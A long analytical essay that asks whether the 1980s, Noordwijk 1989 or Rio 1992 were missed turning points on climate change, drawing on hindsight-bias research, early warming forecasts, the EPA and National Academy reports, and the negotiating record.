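Historians have fewer false alarms to deal with, because they know which events came to nothing. But knowing an outcome can also lead them to judge it more foreseeable than it was, a tendency called hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on this bias with students in Israel.

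In the first experiment, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing what had happened. The others made the same estimates after reading an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. Fischhoff assigned these outcomes at random, so most of these students had received false information.

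Students who read that the British had won put the probability of a British victory at 57%, compared with 34% among those who read no ending. Those who read that the Gurkhas had won put the probability of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21% among those who read no ending. In all 24 comparisons, across four events, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. Students who believed the British had won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses.

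In the second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. The average gap was still 9.2 points. In the third, students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. Historians have a similar task, because they must work out how a situation looked to people who did not know how it would end.

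Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), by Chen and colleagues, found a clear effect among 890 participants, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (2025), by Seda and colleagues, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a small effect of 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The second failure, a 2024 study by Pinto, also examined depressive symptoms and reports its result in almost the same words as Seda's paper, so the two may describe the same study. Ten percentage points is therefore better treated as Fischhoff's own result than as a standard correction.

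Hindsight bias affects accounts of missed turning points in two opposite ways. Because the world did warm, people may overestimate how foreseeable this was in the 1980s and judge that decade's politicians too harshly. But knowing that the negotiations failed can also make their failure look inevitable. Rich's claim that the world had an excellent chance goes against this second effect, while Caldwell's view that there was never any chance may partly result from it.

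One safeguard, proposed in *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025), is for historians to publish predictions about what closed archives contain, state how confident they are, and check the predictions when the files open. A historian who thought that industry had determined the American position at Noordwijk could say in advance which letters and meetings she expected to find. This would test her account of what happened, though no archive can show what would have followed from a different decision.

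### Knowing that a choice matters

An obvious reply to Danto is that people can know a choice is important without knowing how anyone will describe it later. A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation, for example, knows that her decision is momentous. *What did Danto show?* likewise says his argument has negligible practical importance, since everyone already knows that confirming an explanation requires waiting for events.

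The reply succeeds against the argument itself. A delegate at Noordwijk needed to judge only that a great deal was at stake, that the meeting could go more than one way, and that later opportunities would probably be worse. He could make these forecasts, well or badly, without being able to say "this is where the world missed its chance", and Danto gives no reason to think such forecasts are impossible.

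Eight of the ten cables that the diplomats scored highest concerned major events of the 1970s, such as the Iranian Revolution and the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty. But the same scores produced hundreds of false alarms and missed most of what historians later selected. Enz (2015) notes a similar problem in individual lives, where small decisions can make large differences that nobody notices until long afterwards, which psychologists call "retrospective causality". The reply to Danto is much more convincing for a treaty negotiation, which everyone involved recognises as a decision, than for a routine change in hiring policy.

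Even at a treaty negotiation, it is hard to forecast later opportunities. A smoker may know for decades that he should stop without knowing which year will be too late. Delegates in 1989 could expect further negotiations, and governments did meet again in Rio less than three years later. Someone who fully accepted the danger of warming could still reasonably have believed that waiting for the next conference would do little harm. Evidence that scientists and officials understood the danger in the 1980s therefore only partly answers whether people could recognize a turning point at the time.

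## What was recognised between 1979 and 1988

In the 1980s, a scientist or politician could recognise that warming would come without concluding that it called for action, or that action was urgent. Many people who expected several degrees of warming thought there was plenty of time to decide how to respond. They could have seen that an opportunity to act might be lost only if they believed action was urgent, so a correct forecast from 1979 is weak evidence that anyone could tell the opportunity existed.

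### The forecasts of 1979

The JASON physicists began working on climate in 1977 without a sponsor, because several of them were interested. Using a simpler model than the specialists had, they calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 2 to 3 °C, with about 10 °C at the poles and 0.7 °C at the equator. However, *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) quotes their conclusion that "now is not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions".

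Jule Charney's panel at the National Academy of Sciences considered only how well anyone could estimate the effect of more carbon dioxide on the climate. Its members looked for a physical process, overlooked by modellers, that might make the warming negligible, and found none. They estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3 °C of warming, give or take 1.5 °C. They thought the oceans might delay this warming by several decades, and they considered its social consequences outside their expertise. The report's well-known warning against a wait-and-see policy comes from the foreword by Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's Climate Research Board. At a meeting that October, members of his board complained of "hurried and irregular procedures" and of people treating the report as the board's official position.

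Charney's estimate has lasted extremely well. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was still 3 °C. Readers in 1979 had less reason to trust it. A year earlier, the National Defense University had asked 24 climate specialists how the temperature of the northern hemisphere would change by 2000. On average they gave cooling and warming a 35% chance each, and little change 30%. *Carbon Dioxide and the Greenhouse Effect*, Einhorn and Charo's 1986 review of possible legislation, reports those results and lists ten estimates of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, ranging from 0.1 to 9.6 °C. A second Academy panel, in 1982, acknowledged much more uncertainty than Charney's had.

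The survey and Charney's report conflict less than they seem to, because the specialists were forecasting the next 25 years and Charney's panel was estimating the eventual warming. A careful reader of both could have expected little visible change by 2000 and several degrees of warming later. Nathaniel Rich's claim in *Losing Earth* that scientists understood nearly everything by 1979 is fair for the eventual warming, but much less so for its pace and the harm it would do.

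The public heard little of this. Science magazine headlined its article on the Charney report "Gloomsday Predictions Have No Fault", but the New York Times covered the report deep inside the paper, according to the American Institute of Physics.

### Exxon's projections

Oil companies made similar forecasts. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the known projections of global temperature that Exxon's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04 °C of warming per decade.

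The researchers also calculated a skill score, on which 100% means a perfect forecast and zero means one no better than assuming that the temperature will not change. Exxon's projections averaged 72%. Those James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

Nobody at Exxon could have known these scores, because they depend on temperatures measured decades later. In 1982 a manager there had a forecast that agreed with most of the published ones. Supran and his colleagues found that academic and government scientists forecast warming about as well, so Exxon knew nothing important about it that the government didn't. The result is damaging to Exxon because the industry's lobbyists told Congress after 1989 that the science was too uncertain to act on, when the company's own scientists had been making forecasts in line with that science for years.

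Shell's staff had reached a similar view of the science. *The Greenhouse Effect* (Jacobs, Griffiths and colleagues, 1988), a confidential study completed in 1986, told the company's environmental committee that man-made carbon dioxide "is believed to warm the earth". Such evidence shows that the companies expected warming, but it doesn't show whether anyone in them thought the 1980s were the time to prevent it.

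### An alarm about synthetic fuels

A few scientists connected the forecasts to a particular decision. In July 1979, during an energy crisis, President Jimmy Carter proposed spending $88 billion to make liquid fuels from coal and shale, which release more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil. Gordon MacDonald, the geophysicist who led the JASON study, argued against the subsidies in the Washington Post. He also wrote to the president of the National Academy, hoping that the country would try to understand the long-term consequences before it committed so much money. The ecologist George Woodwell made a similar protest to one of Carter's officials. Both were worried about what is now called lock-in, in which investments, institutions and habits built around one course make it harder to change.

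In April 1980 Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, wrote that it would be a disservice to alarm the public about hazards that were "so speculative and uncertain" at a time of national trauma over energy and inflation. That June, Congress passed the Energy Security Act, which set a goal of producing two million barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1992. The Act also ordered the National Academy of Sciences to study how the synthetic fuel programme would affect the climate.

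By the time the Academy reported in 1983, the synthetic fuels programme was dead. MacDonald and Woodwell had identified an important decision while it was still open and lost the argument, but the harm they feared never came. Nobody now lists the Energy Security Act among the missed turning points on climate. MacDonald and Woodwell also had an easier case to make than later campaigners, because they were asking the government not to build something, whereas limiting emissions would have meant replacing what already existed.

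Another Academy panel, chaired by the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling and including Woodwell, was already considering the economic and social side of the problem. In the spring of 1980 it concluded, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." The panel was betting that waiting would do little harm, but that depended on how quickly governments could act as well as on how quickly scientists could learn.

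According to Einhorn and Charo, the economist Lester Lave estimated that scientists might need until 2000 to verify their models. Governments might then take decades to agree on a remedy, and switching to other fuels would take decades more. No substantial cut in emissions seemed possible before the latter part of the 21st century, so Lave concluded that prevention was a waste of effort and people should rely on adapting.

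Lave's delays could equally support an argument for starting at once. Advocates of immediate action compared controls on carbon dioxide to an insurance policy that the country should buy while premiums were low. They disagreed with Lave mainly about whether early action could achieve anything at a bearable price.

### The EPA's answer

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to calculate this. In EPA's *Can we delay a greenhouse warming*, published in October 1983, Stephen Seidel and Dale Keyes estimated that the world could warm by 2 °C by the middle of the next century and by 5 °C by 2100. They then worked out how many years various policies would postpone the first 2 °C. Einhorn and Charo give their results:

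| Policy | Delay in reaching 2 °C |
|---|---|
| Tax on fuels in proportion to their carbon dioxide, up to 100% of the price | None measurable |
| The same tax at twice the rates, in every country | 5 years |
| Ban on shale oil | None significant |
| Ban on shale oil and synthetic fuels | 5 years |
| Ban on coal, phased in over 20 years | 15 years |
| Ban on coal and shale oil | 25 years |

Freeman (2021), in *The Environmental Protection Agency's Role in U.S. Climate Policy*, finds it "eye-popping" that the agency discussed such measures in public. She describes the steepest tax as 300%, while Einhorn and Charo's figures imply 200% on the most polluting fuel. These may be the same tax, since a 200% tax would raise the fuel's price to 300% of what it had been.

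Seidel and Keyes judged a coal ban economically and politically infeasible. One difficulty, Einhorn and Charo explain, was that power stations then under construction might still be running in 2050. Another was that the United States, the Soviet Union and China, which together held 82% of the world's coal, would have had to give up between $1 trillion and $2.5 trillion in revenue. The agency therefore recommended more research on living in a warmer climate.

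Many readers took the EPA's answer to *Can we delay a greenhouse warming* to be "not much". Science News' *Long Hot Future* (1983) was subtitled "Warmer Earth Appears Inevitable". A scientist from Oak Ridge National Laboratory objected to this reading at a conference the same year. In a paper with the same title as the EPA's, he pointed out that methane, nitrous oxide and other gases contributed to the EPA's scenarios and that their role was poorly understood.

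The agency's own figures support him. It calculated that uncertainty about the other gases could bring the 2 °C date forward by 15 years or push it back by 30. That 45-year range is much larger than the effect of the strictest ban on fuels. An analyst who took it seriously could not have been confident about whether policy would achieve a little or a lot.

The policies also looked weak because the agency judged them against 2 °C of warming. It expected the world to reach that level in around 2040, when a ban on coal and shale oil that began in 2000 would have had only a few decades to take effect. The projected effect by 2100 was substantial. Nierenberg and colleagues note that, by the agency's projections, the ban would have reduced warming in that year from 5 °C to 3.5 °C, a difference slightly larger than all the warming people had caused by 2025.

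Seidel and Keyes also understood that waiting would make the shift from fossil fuels more expensive. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted in an interview with Seidel, they wrote that the shift could perhaps happen "more gradually and therefore less expensively if energy policies were adopted now". But Seidel told Gizmodo that none of the policies had seemed at all likely to be used. When he looked through the report again decades later, he could not find the word "wind". He and Keyes had no cheap alternative to coal with which to begin an early shift.

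### *Changing Climate*

The Academy published *Changing Climate*, the study that Congress had ordered, within days of the EPA's. William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and had worked on the JASON report, chaired the committee. The study was nearly 500 pages long and covered subjects from the carbon cycle to farming.

| | EPA | National Academy |
|---|---|---|
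| Main subject | Whether policy could delay the warming | What rising carbon dioxide would do to climate and society |
| Carbon dioxide | Twice the pre-industrial level by 2060 | 600 ppm around 2070 |
| Warming | 2 °C by about 2040, 5 °C by 2100 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C for a doubling, more probably in the lower part of the range |
| Rise in sea level | 48 to 380 cm by 2100 | About 70 cm in the next 100 years |
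| Advice | Research on adaptation and on the uncertainties | Research, including on alternative fuels, and no near-term change in energy policy |

Nierenberg called for "concern, but not panic". But his committee warned in the summary, "We may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined." It also suggested that greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide might be a more practical place to start.

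People disagreed about how different the two reports were. Seidel told Gizmodo that their underlying science was probably 98% identical. Time's *Government studies warn of dramatic changes in climate* also treated them as agreeing, and called the week's doomsday headlines unduly alarmist. Nierenberg and colleagues call the scientific conclusions "very different". The estimates in the table are close for carbon dioxide but far apart for the upper limit of sea-level rise, so the size of the difference seems to depend on the subject. Joseph Smagorinsky, who wrote the Academy's chapter on climate models, accused the EPA of being "hell-bent on coming up with spectacular numbers". The Reagan administration used the Academy's report to dismiss the EPA's as overblown.

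So far, the Academy does not appear to have underestimated the rise in carbon dioxide. If the concentration keeps rising at its average rate from 2016 to 2025, it will reach about 545 ppm in 2070, well below the committee's figure of 600 ppm. The agency's nearer-term estimate of warming looks reasonable, since at the current rate the world will be 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation in the late 2040s. But the agency's figure of 5 °C for 2100 now looks much too high.

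### The dispute over Nierenberg

In 2008 the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell accused Nierenberg of distorting the report. They argue in *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* that by 1980 scientists were coming to agree that the world should limit carbon dioxide. They say Nierenberg thought people would easily adapt, so he rewrote the summary and conclusions to emphasise the committee economists' views and play down its physical scientists' concerns. They also suggest that politics influenced him, since he had served on Reagan's transition team.

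If they are right, the experts could see by 1980 that it was time to act, and one man hid this from the politicians. The lesson would be to prevent editors from distorting scientific advice. Nierenberg and colleagues reply that there was no such consensus to hide. They argue that the people best placed to judge thought it was too early for major policies, and that politicians who waited were following the advice they had received.

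Nicolas Nierenberg, the first author of the reply, is the chairman's son. That is a reason to look closely at the evidence, but much of it comes from the committee's own papers:

- The Academy's climate board first asked Nierenberg to lead the work in October 1979, a year before Reagan's election.
- Congress had asked for a study of social and economic effects, so the presence of economists needs no special explanation.
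- Jesse Ausubel wrote most of the summary chapter, with some editing by Nierenberg.
- At a meeting in March 1982 the committee agreed that "talk about mitigation is premature".
- All but two of the outside reviewers thought the draft had struck a good balance.

Oreskes and her co-authors emphasise the objections of the physicist Alvin Weinberg, one of the two dissenting reviewers. He complained that the draft gave an impression of "let's cool it", and he wanted the committee to recommend nuclear power. The other dissenter thought the committee should have been more reassuring.

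The two sides also disagree about the statement that warming was more likely to be in the lower part of Charney's range. Oreskes and her co-authors say that Nierenberg inserted it without evidence. Nierenberg and colleagues trace it to a panel under Gunter Weller, which had compared past warming with the rise in carbon dioxide. If the concentration before industrialisation was well below 300 ppm, carbon dioxide had risen a lot while the world had warmed only slightly. Doubling the concentration would then cause less than about 3 °C of warming, unless something else had been cooling the climate. Scientists have since found that particles of pollution had been doing so by reflecting sunlight, which hid part of the warming. The statement was probably too optimistic, but it came from a reasoned argument in the report.

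The evidence in the reply is incomplete. It was written without the exact draft that reviewers saw or the committee's answers to them, because neither could be found. It also relies on the memory of John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, who wrote 24 years later that he would not have let the report go forward over a member's explicit objection, and minutes do not record objections that people kept to themselves. Still, Oreskes and her co-authors have to explain why scientists as eminent and independent as Woodwell and Roger Revelle would have signed a summary they disagreed with.

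Other documents are also evidence against an early consensus for action. The JASON physicists advised against far-reaching measures, Schelling's panel expected to have time to learn more, and the EPA proposed no immediate limits on fuel despite its alarming forecasts. Nierenberg and colleagues have the better evidence on the main factual question of whether scientists broadly agreed by 1980 that governments should restrict carbon dioxide.

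This does not settle whether people *could* tell that waiting was risky. Suomi had warned in 1979 that people might wait until it was too late, and by 1983 anyone could have combined the oceans' delaying effect on warming, Lave's estimate of how slowly governments would move, and the EPA's figures for 2100. The evidence justified cheap precautions, but it much less clearly justified a ban on coal, the only measure in the EPA's study that would have delayed the warming by more than five years.

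### Urgency, from 1985 to 1988

Expert opinion changed quickly in the mid-1980s. After a meeting in Villach, Austria, around the end of 1980, an international group of scientists judged it premature to plan controls on carbon dioxide. In October 1985, an expert conference organised by the World Meteorological Organization and two other international bodies called for a long-term policy response.

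The main discovery was the importance of other greenhouse gases, which the Oak Ridge scientist had raised as an uncertainty in 1983. In *The Greenhouse Effect*, Abrahamson and Ciborowski (1988) describe it as the only development since 1984 that had fundamentally changed the policy issues. These gases brought the expected warming much closer, and most of them would be very hard to control. That made it more urgent to limit carbon dioxide if society wanted to limit the warming at all. They wrote that keeping carbon dioxide below 500 ppm would require effective steps "soon". At the recent rate of increase, carbon dioxide will pass that level in the early 2050s.

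Politicians heard the same message. Shabecoff (1986), in *Swifter Warming of Globe Foreseen*, reported on a Senate hearing that June at which scientists and senators agreed that the danger had moved "from hypothesis to imminent reality" and needed quick action. This is clear evidence that some influential people thought action was urgent three years before the Noordwijk conference, though the people at one hearing are not a representative sample of scientists or senators.

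In 1987 the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation in Washington, went further. Its researcher Irving Mintzer had built a computer model that included all the main greenhouse gases. Associated Press' *Curbing Energy Use Seen Delaying Greenhouse Effect* quotes his conclusion that people "no longer appear to have the opportunity to avoid a substantial greenhouse warming altogether". In his view, at least part of the chance to prevent warming had already gone before the Noordwijk meeting.

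Mintzer still thought policy could make a difference. He calculated when the world would be irreversibly committed to a warming of about 3 to 8 °F (1.7 to 4.4 °C), and found that the date varied by roughly six decades depending on what governments did. An all-out effort could postpone it until after 2075, but would require each person to use 31% to 37% less energy. He also estimated that waiting 30 years to act would add between 0.25 and 0.8 °C to the eventual warming. UNEP's recent estimate of 0.1 °C for every five years of current emissions would come to 0.6 °C over 30 years, which is within his range.

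The Associated Press also reported that the EPA had found in 1983 that no policy could delay the warming, whereas the claim four years earlier had been that policy could not delay it much. The AP added that the agency had considered only carbon dioxide. Both of the AP's statements conflict with the agency's figures.

Until 1988 the experts relied mainly on forecasts. In 1983 Weller's panel had looked for signs of the greenhouse effect in the temperature record and concluded that the data did not yet confirm it. On 23 June 1988 Hansen testified to senators that he was 99% sure the Earth had been growing warmer and that this was more than a brief fluctuation, according to the introduction to Revkin's *Endless Summer*. His 99% applied to the warming trend itself. He was also willing to link the trend to greenhouse gases, but many of his colleagues were not. In 1990 the IPCC's scientists still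 thought they would need another decade to make that link.

Hansen's testimony mattered more for removing a common reason to wait than for its forecast, which had hardly changed since the Charney report. Within days, delegates in Toronto were calling for a cut in emissions by a set date.

News readers that summer could still have drawn opposite conclusions about how much time was left. GovInfo's *Shabecoff, Philip*, an index to articles that members of Congress placed in the official record, lists a June article headlined "Global Warming Has Begun, Expert Tells Senate", with a subheading about a sharp cut in fossil fuels. It also lists a July article headlined "Major Greenhouse Impact Is Unavoidable, Experts Say".

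## Whether another choice was available: Noordwijk 1989 and Rio 1992

In November 1989, less than a year and a half after the Toronto conference, environment ministers met at Noordwijk and failed to agree on a date for stabilising emissions. Nobody can observe what would have happened if they had agreed, but some accounts are much more plausible than others, and political scientists have rules for judging which ones are.

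Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed the rules that most later scholars have adopted, in a 1996 book on counterfactuals in world politics. A commentary on them, University of Turku's *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020), lists six:

- Clarity: state exactly what changes and what should follow, and change one cause at a time.
- Logical consistency: avoid assumptions that contradict one another or the change itself.
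- Minimal rewriting: alter as few well-established facts as possible.
- Theoretical consistency: rely on well-established ideas about how one thing leads to another.
- Statistical consistency: respect well-established statistical patterns.
- Projectability: use generalisations that researchers can test on other, real cases.

The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that America would have grown almost as fast without railways, because inventors would have developed cars sooner. His argument broke the rule of logical consistency, because people with the technology to build cars could also have built railways.

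For Noordwijk, the rule of minimal rewriting matters most. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, Levy (2015) recommends looking for events that could easily have gone the other way, such as the American presidential election of 2000, which was decided by a few disputed ballots in Florida. An option that leaders rejected can also qualify if they came close to choosing it, but not if they ignored it because they thought it would cost too much or damage them politically, since a historian would then have to change their beliefs or circumstances too. A small change may also make no difference to later events. Levy cites Frank Harvey's conclusion that Al Gore would probably have invaded Iraq as well.

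A counterfactual also becomes less likely with each step it requires. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, imagines that Mozart lived to 65 and founded a new artistic style that eventually prevented both world wars. If that story needs five steps and each has a 50% chance, the whole has about a 3% chance.

### The Toronto target

In June 1988, more than 300 scientists and policy makers from 46 countries met in Toronto for the World Conference on The Changing Atmosphere. Their statement (1988) called for the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 20% from 1988 levels by 2005, as an initial goal. About half of the cut would come from using energy more efficiently and half from changing how countries produced it. They expected poorer countries to need significantly more energy, so rich countries would have had to cut by more than 20% to meet the global goal.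 They also wrote that stabilising the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would require cutting emissions by more than half.

The Toronto statement committed no government to anything, but it gave negotiators a figure and a date to argue about. The ministers at Noordwijk later referred to Toronto as a "scientific" conference. The Dutch government spent months drafting a declaration for Noordwijk. According to UPI (1989), the proposals at Noordwijk included a freeze on emissions at then-current levels by 2000 and cuts of 20% by 2005.

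### The argument in Washington

William Reilly, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, was to lead the American delegation. At a White House meeting in October, he proposed talks with other countries about stabilising the atmosphere, presumably meaning emissions, by the end of the century. He also wanted to host a meeting in 1990 to begin negotiating a treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Meeting Under a Cloud* reported, from unnamed sources, that the president's chief of staff, John Sununu, and his science adviser, Allan Bromley, opposed both ideas. Only the State Department supported Reilly, and officials discussed whether he should go to the Netherlands.

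The State Department might have been a stronger ally. In February 1989 James Baker, the secretary of state, had said that governments probably could not wait to act until they had resolved every uncertainty. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (Hecht and Tirpak, 1995), an account written from an American perspective, reports that he then withdrew from the subject because of a possible conflict of interest. Imagining that Baker stayed involved requires changing very little of the history, though nobody can say whether he would have won the argument.

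The White House also had practical reasons to prefer the IPCC as a forum. American officials chaired its working group on policy responses, and more developing countries took part, many of them wary of limits that might slow their growth. *White House Gears Up for Assault on Global Warming*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes an official as saying, "Let's not get ahead of the science or the economics."

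The week before the conference, 40 Democratic senators wrote to President Bush to ask for "a decisive U.S. role". J. Bennett Johnston, who wrote the letter, chaired the Senate's energy committee and represented Louisiana, an oil-producing state, so concern about warming evidently extended beyond the usual environmentalists. But according to the Los Angeles Times, the senators mainly complained that Bush had rejected Reilly's plan to begin treaty negotiations. The demand for a 20% cut by the end of the century came from environmental groups. The 40 signers were also fewer than the two-thirds majority the Senate needs to ratify a treaty, which is 67 votes if every senator takes part.

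By Levy's standard, the American government did consider a different choice in 1989, and it had high-level supporters. The choice was modest, since Reilly wanted to discuss a goal and start negotiations, neither of which meant accepting a binding limit.

### What the ministers agreed

At the conference on 6 and 7 November, the United States, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union refused both the freeze by 2000 and the later cuts. Reilly told reporters that his government supported stabilisation in principle but had "not yet costed out the changes". His agency estimated that Americans would need cars at least twice as efficient. British delegates said there was too little scientific agreement on how emissions affected the climate. The Japanese argued that their country was already far ahead of the others and should not be grouped with them.

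UPI did not report the Soviet Union's reason. One influence may have been the climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who believed that a warmer climate would benefit Soviet farming. Hecht and Tirpak report that he called efforts to reduce greenhouse gases "a crime against humanity".

The Dutch ambassador sent the final text to the United Nations, which published it as UN General Assembly's *Protection of Global Climate for Present and Future Generations of Mankind* (1989). Three of its thirty paragraphs matter most here:

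| Paragraph | What ministers agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | It was "timely to investigate" numerical targets for carbon dioxide | The targets themselves, which the IPCC would analyse |
| 16 | Industrialised countries should stabilise their emissions "as soon as possible" | The level, which the IPCC and a conference in November 1990 would consider, and the date |
| 29 | Governments should conclude a framework convention by 1992 at the latest | Nearly all of its content, including what "action to deal with greenhouse gas emissions" would mean |

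Paragraph 16 does mention the year 2000, which it attributes to "many industrialized nations". It also cites the Toronto target as an example of a cut whose feasibility countries should investigate.

This text is hard to reconcile with Nathaniel Rich's claim in *Losing Earth* that the major powers came "within several signatures" of endorsing a binding framework. The ministers were negotiating a declaration, which creates no legal obligation and needs no ratification. Governments began negotiating the convention itself only in February 1991. If the four objectors had agreed, paragraph 16 would have recorded the date as the view of all the industrialised nations instead of many of them. An interviewer for Common Edge later went further than Rich and credited Sununu with blocking an "emissions treaty".

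A different result at Noordwijk is easy to imagine because it would have committed governments to so little. Still, it would have taken more than for the United States to change its mind, since Britain and Japan had given their own reasons for refusing. They might well have followed an American lead, but no document from the conference proves it.

The vague wording allowed governments to present the result as a success, though Greenpeace called the agreement a disaster. A White House statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1989) announced that the United States had agreed that industrialised countries should stabilise their emissions "as soon as possible". It did not mention that many of them wanted to do so by 2000.

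The British junior environment minister David Trippier told Parliament he was pleased that Britain had helped to secure agreement on carbon dioxide, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of debates. When an MP asked how much British emissions would fall as a result, Trippier gave no figure and said the details of the stabilisation were still to come. The following March another MP asked what the government had done to stabilise emissions by 2000, as though Britain had agreed to that date. Chris Patten, the environment secretary, replied that governments would first have to consider the basis for stabilisation later that year (Hansard, 1990).

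### From Noordwijk to Rio

The work that ministers had left to later meetings went ahead. *Global warming ignites Assembly action; Brazil will host 1992 conference* reports that in December 1989 the UN's 159 members agreed by consensus to draft a climate convention as soon as possible. The promised conference, held in Geneva in November 1990, again produced no firm goal or date. The United States, the Soviet Union and Saudi Arabia resisted limits.

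Other governments had moved, however. Margaret Thatcher said in Geneva that it would be folly to wait for absolute scientific proof, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Global-Warming Conference Sets No Goals on Gases*. Only a year earlier her delegates had objected to deadlines because the science was too uncertain. By the middle of 1991 most of the large industrialised countries had announced national targets, which Hecht and Tirpak list:

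- Germany: a cut of 25 to 30% from 1987 levels by 2005
- Britain: a return to 1990 levels by 2005
- Canada: a return to 1990 levels by 2000, for all greenhouse gases except the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that the Montreal Protocol covers
- Japan: stable emissions per person by 2000
- France: stable emissions of two tonnes of carbon per person by 2000

These targets are hard to compare, and a country with a growing population could stabilise its emissions per person while its total rose. But by September 1991 the United States was isolated from its industrialised partners in rejecting mandatory cuts, the Los Angeles Times reported from Nairobi (*U.S. Balks as Global Warming Talks End*, 1991). Agreement on a firm date would have required four governments to change their minds in 1989, but mainly one in 1992. By that measure, Rio has a better claim than Noordwijk to be the missed turning point.

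The American position had also become very firm. In April 1992, shortly before the final session, the administration released an analysis finding that existing programmes would bring American emissions in 2000 to within 1.5 to 6% of stabilisation. Other governments assumed that the United States could now accept a date for stabilisation. Senior White House officials still refused because, if faster economic growth or cheaper fuel raised emissions, a binding commitment would force the government to adopt costly policies.

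Sununu had resigned as chief of staff in December 1991. Those who blame him for Noordwijk usually imagine a White House without him, and the spring of 1992 shows how one behaved. It made a concession on aid to developing countries but none on binding targets. The comparison is imperfect because Richard Darman and Michael Boskin, the budget director and chief economist who had shared his doubts, were still there, and the industry's lobbyists were much better organised than in 1989. But it makes it harder to believe that Sununu alone prevented a binding limit.

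British negotiators broke the deadlock by drafting a text at the State Department that both sides could accept. Bush agreed to it and telephoned other leaders to win them over. Several European governments accepted it reluctantly so that he would attend the Earth Summit. The resulting passage, in Article 4 of the convention, is convoluted. One clause recognises that returning to "earlier levels" of emissions by the end of the decade would help, without saying which levels. The next requires industrialised countries to report on their policies "with the aim of" returning to 1990 levels, without giving a date. Read together, the clauses set an aim of 1990 levels by 2000, but neither makes it an obligation.

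The convention's ultimate objective is much more ambitious. Governments agreed to stabilise the concentration of greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate, as Climate Policy Info Hub explains. But they set no date or figure for that objective. They set a rough date and figure only for yearly emissions, and meeting that aim could not stabilise the concentration.

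### Emissions in 2000

Taken together, the industrialised countries met the aim, with greenhouse gas emissions in 2000 about 3% below the 1990 level. This was almost entirely because industry collapsed in the former Soviet bloc, where emissions fell by more than a third. Emissions rose by about 8% in the other industrialised countries, and by about 14% in the United States.

Germany and Britain did reduce their emissions, but much of the fall in both countries had causes other than climate policy. Inefficient factories and power stations closed in the former East Germany, and British electricity companies replaced coal with cheaper gas. Hecht and Tirpak note that in 1991 many people already thought Germany could reach its target only because of an emissions "windfall" from reunification.

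At Noordwijk, the Soviet Union refused to freeze its emissions by 2000. The delegates could hardly have planned for what followed. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989, two days after they finished, and the Soviet Union's successor states later beat that target by a huge margin without intending to.

A firm target for the industrialised countries as a group would therefore have required nothing that did not happen anyway. It could have reduced emissions only if it had applied to each country separately. Outside the former Soviet bloc, industrialised countries emitted roughly 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fuel in 1990 and roughly 11 billion in 2000. If the increase was steady and a strict freeze had prevented all of it, the arithmetic is:

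- emissions avoided: 10 years × an average of 0.5 billion tonnes = 5 billion tonnes
- effect on the air, if land and ocean absorb half: 5 ÷ 7.8 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.3 ppm

The atmospheric CO2 concentration rose by about 15 ppm during the decade. Even this small saving is a generous estimate, since the Noordwijk proposal was to stabilize emissions by 2000 and would have allowed them to rise until then.

So a firm date could have mattered only by leading to something else, such as earlier investment in clean energy or deeper cuts after 2000. The United States offers some evidence, because it soon had a president who wanted the target. In April 1993 Bill Clinton committed the country to returning to 1990 levels by 2000. Congress rejected his energy tax, his administration relied on a plan of 50 measures, many of them voluntary, and emissions kept rising. His commitment was not legally binding, so a treaty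 might have given him a stronger argument in Congress, but Congress would have had to approve the treaty too.

The path from Noordwijk to Rich's 1.5 °C had at least five steps. The United States and the other objectors would have had to accept the date, negotiators to make it binding, the Senate to ratify it, and governments to keep to it and then agree on the much harder global cut of 20%. If each step had an even chance, the whole path had Lebow's 3% chance. If each had a very hopeful 80% chance, the whole path had about a one in three chance. These figures could be too low, because success at one step might have made the next more likely. Even so, Rich's "excellent" chance requires great confidence in every step.

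### The ozone precedent

Sununu later told Rich that a deal at Noordwijk "couldn't have happened", because other leaders only wanted to appear to support one. Hecht and Tirpak partly agree. They suggest that for many European governments, targets had become a symbolic way to show leadership by challenging the United States. In December 1991 the European Community agreed on a strategy that included a tax on carbon and energy, but it had still not introduced the tax when Hecht and Tirpak wrote. Their suggestion about motives is speculative, and they say other interpretations are possible. They also note that some European ministers wanted targets to put pressure on their own finance and trade ministries, which is a serious reason to want them.

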